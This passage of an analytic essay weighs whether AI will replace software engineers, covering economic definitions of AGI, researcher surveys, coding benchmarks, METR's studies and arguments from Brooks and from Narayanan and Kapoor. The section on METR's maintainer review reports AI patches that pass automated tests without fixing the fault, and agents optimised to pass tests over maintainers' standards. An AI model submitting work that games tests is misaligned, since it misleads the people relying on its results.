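Nilsson revised his test, which at first required machines to be able to perform people's jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he later explained that employers did not need to have actually automated the jobs, and that it was enough to test "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". One of his reasons was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips had.

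MIRI's article suggests running the employment test with vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial truck licence. The machine would have to pass the exams for every job on the list. The article describes this as a little unfair, because no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. In this respect, the employment test is much harder than a comparison with any one human, even a very able one.

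If the economic definitions are about capability, the replacement argument is incomplete. A machine that could do most engineers' jobs would support premise 1, at least for those jobs. Premise 3, that an employer who can have a machine do all of a worker's tasks doesn't need the worker, would still require separate support.

The alternative is to require that machines have actually replaced people, which is the evidence Aguilera Briones wanted before judging a claim under these definitions. If AGI means AI that has replaced most workers, then by definition most workers will have been replaced when AGI arrives. That prediction is no use to an engineer who wants to know what will happen, because nobody could recognise AGI until the jobs had already gone. It also leaves open whether engineers would be among the workers who remain.

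AI may become able to do people's work some time before it replaces them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists, the date when people use it widely, and the date when it measurably affects the economy. American manufacturing productivity rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption. They also point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

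### Tasks and occupations in surveys of AI researchers

The survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cited, with its dates of 2047 and 2116, shows how much the wording of an economic definition can matter. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some participants estimated the probability of a milestone by given years, and others estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. Grace and colleagues then combined the two sets of answers.

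"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports survey forecasts for two milestones that sound nearly identical. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening by 2047. "Full automation of labor" arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The combined forecast of the 774 participants who answered this question gave it an even chance by 2116.

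If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation consists of tasks, it is hard to see why automating all occupations would take another 70 years. Grace and colleagues call the difference surprising and discuss framing as a possible cause. Before answering the question about all occupations, participants estimated when machines could fully take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon's day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Participants may also believe that a job is more than the tasks in its description. The survey results don't establish which explanation is right, but either would help explain why people who agree that AI will do all of an engineer's tasks can disagree about whether it will replace the engineer.

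Slow adoption by employers does not explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked when occupations would be automatable, not when employers would automate them. It also told participants to ignore aspects of an occupation for which being human is an advantage in itself, so a law requiring a human engineer's signature would not have counted against full automation.

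*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* had earlier reported the same gap in a survey answered by 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation within 122 years.

These forecasts are now old, and researchers were already revising them quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation 48 years closer. Sarma and colleagues cite two later forecasts. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose first results were published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about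 2033 in early 2026, though the site sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. Neither forecast directly updates the 2116 figure, because they concern different milestones. The 2023 survey is better evidence about how people understand "task" and "occupation" than about when engineers might lose their jobs.

### For and against defining AGI by its economic effect

The best argument for economic definitions is that they measure what most people care about. Few people would worry about AGI, or invest in it, if it only did well on tests. Todd's reason for drawing the line at the human level was also economic, and an economic definition addresses it directly.

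A test based on paid work is also harder to pass with one narrow skill. Three pioneers of AI wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI's article quotes this hope as a warning, since machines later beat the best players and still couldn't do anything else. A company that hired such a machine as a programmer would have quickly discovered this limit.

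The main objection is that these definitions make a system's status as AGI depend on market prices as well as on its abilities. A system that did a software engineer's whole job for $50 an hour would give companies good reason to replace their engineers in a country where engineers cost $120 an hour, but not in one where they cost $20. If AGI means AI that is worth hiring in place of people, the same system is an AGI in the first country but not in the second. It could also stop being an AGI in the first country if electricity prices rose enough.

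Profit is an even worse guide to ability. A company with the only capable system might earn $100 billion from it. If a rival released an equally good one for free, most of that profit would vanish, though the first system would be just as capable. Fletcher and Khan find that research definitions of AGI give more weight to adaptation, learning and coping with unfamiliar conditions than to profitability.

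The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* points out another problem with predicting jobs from a machine's ability to do them. A new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did before, so measuring AI against human abilities may be "entirely irrelevant" to how far it replaces people. For example, a company might stop needing someone to maintain its old billing program because AI made it cheap to write a new one every month, even if AI couldn't do the maintenance.

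A defender of economic definitions can answer much of this by asking whether AI can do a specified engineering job, to the standard an employer now accepts, for less than a stated wage, rather than whether it has displaced engineers. This question still concerns paid work, but the answer no longer depends on what rivals charge or how quickly companies reorganise. The claim can also be tested before anyone loses a job, provided that the test is similar to the actual work.

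## What test scores show about doing an engineer's job

Two executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither cited a test that resembled an engineer's work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

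In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counted this as Huang's third such declaration. Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that standard in September, and nobody had shown Astra meeting it. Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. Both men's companies also stood to profit from Astra, which trained on Nvidia's chips.

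A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. The evidence on Turing's conversation test came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The paper also warns against pooling results from different systems. That month OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it. Which model did which part matters when judging Astra, but an employer with access to both would use both.

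### ARC-AGI-3

The result Brockman publicised most was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed on each level.

In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap between Astra's two September scores to the harness. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The adapter helped Astra more than extra thinking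 did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with an adapter, with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times higher. Whether the adapter counts as outside help is a matter of taste. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that people rely on notebooks, calculators and each other, so it isn't obvious why a machine should do without its tools. The adapter score is the better guide for the argument that AI will replace engineers, because an employer gets the model together with its harness. By November, ARC Prize's *Results*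 listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. But engineers also have to learn unfamiliar systems by experimenting with them, and these scores are good evidence that a machine can do that on a very small scale. ARC Prize's human players got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes each, whereas learning a large codebase can take an engineer months. ARC Prize also didn't select its players for skill at puzzles or programming.

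### Ten tasks, and what the sceptics object to

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks. They agreed that AI doing eight of them by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from knowing when to laugh at a film to making a Nobel-standard discovery. The sixth is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert, without just combining existing libraries.

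That task describes part of an engineer's job well, but it sets a higher standard in one respect, because human engineers don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. A machine could fail it and still be as good as the people it would replace. The machine could also win the bet for Brundage by completing eight of the other nine tasks. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten. Astra's work on the proposed Navier–Stokes proof comes close to the tenth task, turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check, though the bet requires this for arbitrary proofs from the literature.

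Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is fair for the Nobel-standard discovery. It judges Astra to be a barely competent AGI, based on three abilities. Astra easily passed on building tools because it wrote its own program libraries during a game. It only just passed on learning because it lost whatever it had learned when a run ended. It was weakest at collaboration. Forrester finds that current models don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague has, and an engineering team would notice these gaps.

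Other sceptics doubt that any score could settle the matter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said in the same article that a high score on a benchmark shows strong performance on that benchmark. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people were confusing performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole.

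These are good objections to announcing AGI but weaker objections to replacing engineers, because employers pay for tasks. Some of Astra's early testers were already thinking about the model this way. Latent Space concluded that it could automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering, and compared paying $100 for two days of GPT-6 with paying a person $200 to $1,000 a day.

### How coding tests are built and scored

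For years the best-known test of AI engineering was SWE-bench, whose problems come from real open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and a report of a fault or missing feature, then writes a patch to fix the fault or add the feature. If the patched code passes the project's automated tests, the problem counts as solved, and nobody has to read the patch. SWE-bench Verified is a version whose problems have been checked by people.

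This kind of scoring can be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the original programmers wrote many of the tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. For instance, a test might require the exact wording of the original programmer's error message. The problem descriptions also cause trouble, because they were often one step in a long conversation, and the agent doesn't see the rest of it.

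Developers now report newer tests as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores from the model's launch in September:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 43.6% |

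OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, but the table shows how much a comparison between models depends on the choice of test. Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with Astra on DeepSWE but almost 39 points behind it on Terminal-Bench.

None of these figures compares a model with a person, either. A score of 74% doesn't mean that Astra is 74% as capable as an engineer or that it outperforms 74% of engineers. To compare them, engineers would have to attempt the same problems under the same conditions, and the result would depend heavily on whether they already knew the code.

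### From a passed test to an accepted change

Scoring by automated tests can also be too generous. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which patches to merge into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), researchers asked maintainers to judge AI agents' patches as they would anybody's. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch.) The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches.

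Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR included human patches in the blind review and adjusted the estimate of about half for how often maintainers accepted them. For example, if maintainers accepted 80 of 100 human patches and 40 of 100 AI patches, the raw acceptance rate for AI would be 40%, but the rate relative to human patches would be 50%.

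daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the core function among the reasons for rejecting patches. In the last case, the patch passed the tests without fixing the fault. For example, a program that checks dates could pass every test on ordinary years and still break on 29 February, and a maintainer who remembered leap years would spot the error.

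The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half isn't an estimate for Astra. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments and resubmits it. For this reason, METR says it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what agents can do. AI developers have since begun to aim directly at the maintainers' standard. Before running Astra on FrontierCode, OpenAI told it to follow the project's conventions, avoid needless complexity and produce "clean, mergeable code".

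Even so, the study describes a problem that better models don't automatically solve. When an agent is trained or ranked on automated tests, the goal is to pass them, but a project's maintainers also care about things nobody wrote a test for. The gap might now be much smaller than half, but higher scores on the same kind of test can't show that.

### How long a task agents can manage

METR also measures how difficult a task has to be before agents start to fail. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. It runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing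 a task that takes those professionals two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than they do.

Current models are too capable for METR's time-horizon tests to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newest model on the page then was an early version of Claude Mythos, and several generations of models have followed it.

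METR gives several reasons why sixteen-hour tasks, which take two full working days, don't represent a large part of an engineer's job. The professionals it timed had never seen the tasks before, so two days is how long the work would take a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish it in an afternoon. The tasks are also unusually clean, because they have to be self-contained and scorable by a program. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the scoring covers all of the work rather than only what an algorithm can check.

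A 50% success rate also doesn't correspond to any human standard, since people fail at long tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore compares how steeply success falls for models and for METR's human testers as tasks get longer. A commenter there says that models had more or less caught up with the testers on this measure by Claude 4.5, though the trend is noisy. So it would be wrong to assume that people have a natural advantage at long tasks, at least when the tasks are as tidy as these.

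### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients paid for. The projects cover 23 fields, including software development, architecture and video animation. They came from 358 freelancers and were worth about $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional around 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. People compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

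When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. Import AI (2026) reports that the rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026, or about 39 projects. Some of the rise may come from the stronger supporting software that Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* used to test newer models. The July figure also predates Astra and covers many kinds of work, so an agent can lose points on tasks unrelated to programming, such as architectural drawing.

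This makes 16.1% a poor estimate of how much of a software engineer's work AI can do. The scoring method is more useful than the number because it applies a client's standard. That standard is much harder to meet than an automated test, since a person looks at the finished product and counts everything wrong with it.

OpenAI's GDPval also tests professional work, using tasks from a range of occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and the Remote Labor Index for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI that scores better on these benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. Even a freelance project begins after the client has decided what to buy, written it down and agreed a price. Staff engineers often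 receive a complaint that "the reports are slow" and have to work out whether the fault is in the program, the database or the way people use the reports.

### Twenty steps at 95%

A job usually takes many steps, and small chances of error add up. Suppose a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the project. The agent would complete the project about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it would succeed about 82% of the time. To finish nine projects out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

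This calculation shows only that agents can't do long jobs without correcting errors, which is also true of humans. It doesn't show that agents can't do long jobs at all, though people sometimes use it to argue that. On average, one of the 20 steps goes wrong, and every project would succeed if someone found and repaired each error.

Even imperfect repair can make a large difference. If the agent, or anyone else, catches and fixes four out of five errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the project succeeds 82% of the time. Fixing nine out of ten raises the success rate to 90%. Many programming errors are easy to catch because the program crashes or a test fails, and the agent can then try again.

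Retrying helps less when the agent keeps failing at the same tasks. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. A second try would raise that to 75% if failures were independent, but only to 58% with the pattern METR found. More tries could not raise it above two-thirds, because the tasks GPT-5 always fails need a different model or a person.

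How the errors are found also matters. Brockman told Stratechery about an OpenAI chip design that the company's model had helped to optimise. With a month left before a deadline, the team chose to run the model for longer rather than study what it had done, because automatic verification had already shown that the changes were correct. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had no such check when he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, he told Roytburg, but "I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours".

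Both jobs succeeded, but only the second needed a person throughout. A test that records whether the work got done would score them the same, although the three hours may be most of an employer's cost.

### What high scores say about premise 1

High scores are strong evidence for premise 1 on one kind of task, a self-contained programming problem with a clear description and a reliable check. On these problems, AI can now do more than produce snippets for a human to assemble. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and the maintainers' verdicts suggest that the evidence gets weaker as the judging gets closer to what a customer would accept, though both sets of results come from models older than today's.

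Going from these test scores to "any cognitive task" requires a guess about the work that the tests leave out. Hardly any of the tests last for months, change the requirements halfway through, or make the agent deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions. An agent might still do all of that well, because the same general abilities probably help, and a model that learns unfamiliar games in minutes may also learn an unfamiliar codebase. But it might instead start every week without what it learned the week before, as Forrester described.

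Low scores are an equally poor reason to think engineers are safe. The best models failed at ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, but by September they no longer did.

A more direct test would be to give an agent an engineer's job for six months, with the same access, colleagues and changing requests, and then ask the company whether it would have preferred the engineer. This would be slow and expensive, and the model would be out of date by the end, which is probably why companies publish shorter tests instead.

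## What software engineers do besides writing code

Over six months in a job, a software engineer would probably spend most of the time on work other than writing code, such as finding out what people want, reading existing programs, tracing faults and sitting in meetings. This is consistent with premise 2 of the replacement argument, that building software consists wholly of cognitive tasks, because asking questions and tracing faults are cognitive tasks too. To refute the premise, a critic must find something that building software requires and that no amount of cognitive ability can supply. To show that engineers keep a role, the critic must also explain why engineers, and not somebody else, have to supply it.

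### How much of the work is coding

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024. They spent about 11% of their working week coding, 12% on meetings and other communication, 9% debugging and 6% designing new systems. They wanted to spend about 20% coding and 15% designing new systems. Only 8% of the 6,000 people invited gave complete answers, and they estimated their own hours during a period when Microsoft was pushing to improve security. Microsoft lists maintaining existing systems, compliance, administration and design reviews among the work that fills the rest of an engineer's time.

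Other surveys give much higher figures. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Today was a Good Day*, a study by Meyer, Barr and colleagues based on 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers, reports that earlier estimates of coding time ranged from 9% to 61%.

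These estimates differ partly because researchers count different tasks as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) contrasts the 11% from Microsoft with an estimate of over 60% that includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In the survey of 21 developers, adding debugging and running tests to the 29% would bring the total to 53%. AI agents now do a lot of debugging and testing, so figures that exclude them understate how much of the week AI could affect.

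### Essence and accident

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) makes the classic argument that better tools can help programmers only to a limited extent. It divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in it, and accidental ones, which come with the current way of producing it. "Accidental" is Aristotle's term here and doesn't mean "by chance". In a payroll program, the essential difficulties include working out what the company owes someone whose night shift runs into a public holiday, while the accidental ones include remembering where the programming language requires a semicolon.

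Brooks gives four reasons why the essential part is hard. Software is complex because programmers merge similar parts, so a bigger program has more different parts. It has to conform to rules that people and institutions made for their own reasons and that can't be deduced from general principles. It keeps changing because users of a successful program think of new uses for it. It is also invisible, with no equivalent of a floor plan on which a client could spot a missing door.

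The big improvements of earlier decades had removed accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level programming languages, which let people write something closer to ordinary notation than to the machine's instructions, with making programmers at least five times as productive. Brooks argued that less remained to gain. Eliminating all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up nine-tenths of their effort, which he doubted. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

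Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it". He had in mind speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human experts. None of these could work out the holiday rule by itself. A system that can is doing essential work, which Brooks's arithmetic does not limit. By "essential" he meant inherent in the software, not reserved for people. He described the essence of a program as a construct of interlocking concepts, and building such a construct is almost purely cognitive work. His account therefore supports premise 2.

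### Deciding, executing and delivering

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar boundary but reach a stronger conclusion in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, integration with other systems, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. People move back and forth between these layers, and every layer requires an understanding of the code and the business.

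They believe that AI has already compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged, so even instant, perfect execution would change little. But they put design in the middle layer, whereas Brooks counted it as part of the essence of building software. If they are right, AI has already taken over some of the work that Brooks thought no tool would take over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better AI will not remove the outer layers. They accept that teams will hand more and more decisions to AI. But a decision that every company can get from the same AI gives none of them an advantage, so people will turn to harder decisions. For example, once AI can choose a sensible layout for any bank's app, people at banks will concentrate on which services their apps should offer. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

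This is a convincing description of 2026, but as a forecast about AGI it depends on there always being a harder question that people can answer better than the machine. It also gives little reason to expect a role for engineers in particular. Deciding which services a bank should offer is usually a job for its managers, so as the decisions left to people become higher-level, they look less like engineering.

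Narayanan and Kapoor make two arguments for the delivery layer. The first is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship critical code that nobody has tested and understood. This is a limitation of current systems, although they say that capability is not why the outer layers have resisted AI. The second is that even if AI became reliable, societies could choose to keep people accountable through norms and law. The engineer would then resemble a crane operator, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting. This second argument is a reason to keep a person whatever the machine can do, so it counts against premise 3 but does not affect premise 2.

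### From lines of code to releases

Their main quantitative evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. The study followed the work through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Lines of code make up files, and developers bundle changes to files into commits. They submit groups of commits to a project as pull requests, and the project packages the accepted code into releases for people to use.

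The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how much each person's output had changed from that person's earlier average, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, raised the number of lines of code by 741%, to about 8.4 times the earlier level. Commits rose by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. With autocomplete and autonomous agents included, the number of lines reached 17.3 times the earlier level and releases rose by 30%. In both cases, lines grew far more than releases. Narayanan and Kapoor report an eightfold increase in lines and 30% more releases, but their figure for lines covers only the agents that work alongside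 the developer, while their figure for releases covers all three kinds of tool.

The release figure is less certain than the others because it covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. It also varied by product. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, while the estimates for GitHub Copilot's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Some of the increase in activity might have happened anyway, since people tend to adopt tools when they are busy. Developers who took up Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, though that is still far below 109%.

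Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. With their fitted values, and with effort at every later stage unchanged, the formula is:

gain at a stage = (0.75 × (gain at the previous stage)^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

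In one highly simplified model, doubling the lines of code increases the number of files by 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase files by only 59%, commits by 32%, pull requests by 20%, projects by 14% and releases by 9%. Agents such as Claude Code raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's maximum for a tool that only writes code. This suggests that by 2025 agents were already helping with the stages after writing code.

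### Amdahl's law

A simpler formula gives the same kind of limit. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when a tool accelerates only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, 10 of them spent coding, and an agent does the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 31 hours, a speed-up of 1.29. If coding took no time, the project would still take 30 hours, a speed-up of 1.33.

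If coding were infinitely fast, the formula would reduce to 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of time spent coding. This reaches ten only when p is nine-tenths, which is Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain. Survey estimates of p range from 9% to 61%, which limits the overall speedup to between 1.10 and 2.56 times.

The formula also works backwards. If s is 8 and the overall speed-up is 1.3, then 1 − 7p/8 = 1/1.3, and p is about 26%. Using the matched figures from the GitHub study gives somewhat lower shares:

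| Tools | Lines of code (s) | Releases (speed-up) | Implied share of work (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working alongside the developer | 8.4 times | 1.2 times | 19% |
| All AI tools together | 17.3 times | 1.3 times | 24% |
| The pair that Narayanan and Kapoor quote | 8 times | 1.3 times | 26% |

These shares fall within the surveys' range, but they are only an illustration, because neither lines of code nor releases measure speed. If an agent writes 400 lines where a developer would have written 100, the number of lines quadruples, but the work isn't finished any sooner. A team that releases once a month may put twice as many features into each release without changing the number of releases. Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, but reviewing eight times as much code could take much longer, or AI could speed up reviewing too.

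### What only the customer can supply

The customer's own decision about what the software should do is the best candidate for something that cognitive ability can't supply. People often settle the specification, the written or unwritten statement of what the software should do, only during development.

Suppose a tennis club wants a program for booking courts. The committee asks for a simple rule: each member may book one court a day, up to a week ahead. The program must do something definite in every case, but the committee has considered only a few. Does a child's booking count towards the parents' limit? Can a member whose game is rained off book again that day? The committee may have no view until a first version is running and one family has taken every court on Saturday morning.

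Brooks wrote that clients in general "do not know what they want" and usually don't know which questions they need to answer. He thought that, even with engineers' help, they could not completely specify modern software before building and trying some versions of it. Better proofs of correctness don't solve this problem, because a proof can establish only that a program meets its specification.

More intelligence would help an AI predict what the committee will choose, but in the strongest cases the committee hasn't decided yet, so there is no decision for the AI to discover. Even if the AI predicted the choice perfectly, the rule about children would become the club's rule only when the committee adopted it. Taken literally, then, premise 2 is false for software that serves other people, because building it requires someone with the standing to decide what it is for.

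That person is on the committee, though, and is not an engineer. The engineer's contribution was to notice that the rule didn't cover children, ask about it and show the committee a version it could react to. All of that is cognitive work, and an agent could do it. It could interview all 300 members instead of three, and build several versions overnight for them to try. Brooks recommended this kind of rapid prototyping for dealing with the essential difficulties, so producing code quickly can also speed up deciding what to build.

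An AGI would overcome some of the older objections to automatic programming. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering* quotes a 1988 article by Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who described a "cocktail party" version of the idea in which a user writes a brief requirement and the machine does everything else. They objected that such a machine would have to be an expert in every domain. That was a strong objection in 1988, but an AGI would come close to having that expertise. They also objected that requirements are never complete and change as the work goes on. This remains true with an AGI, but it only means that the machine has to keep talking to the user.

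Agents have been slower to learn this kind of conversation than coding, plausibly because it is harder to grade in training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, point out that a training program can grade code by running tests, but can't easily grade how well an agent follows open-ended instructions from a customer who has no full specification in mind. The three work at Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. If this diagnosis is correct, the weakness comes from a shortage of suitable training and may not last.

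Even a very good interviewer can't settle a dispute between customers. For example, a sports club's treasurer may want to rent courts to visitors while the members want to keep the courts for themselves. A human engineer couldn't settle this either, except by quietly building the version one side wants. Most clubs would rather decide by vote.

### Customers who build their own software

If an agent can ask the questions, the club secretary may be able to commission the program without an engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that this won't happen. They note that enthusiasts made the same promise for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and "it never happened". In their view, the barrier was always a lack of enough skilled judgment to make good decisions and remain accountable for them, rather than the syntax.

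Brooks observed in 1986 that people, many of whom couldn't write a program, were routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program. These users had taken over part of programmers' work, but demand for programmers kept growing because there was so much other software to write.

Still, a club secretary who stores 300 members' payment details has to make security choices without knowing which ones matter. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. In it, "vibe-coded" commits, where the user tells an agent what to do and doesn't review the code, introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human-only commits. The figure may not be typical, because the developers volunteered their data, and it comes from agents that let users make these mistakes. An AGI that matched a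 good engineer would raise security issues before the secretary thought of them. The secretary might still want a second opinion from someone able to check the work.

More software has appeared since agents arrived. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that after February 2025, growth in new packages (code for other programmers to reuse) jumped to 23% on the main registry for the Python language and 123% on the main one for Rust. The paper notes that these counts don't show how much of the extra software is usable or whether agents caused the increase.

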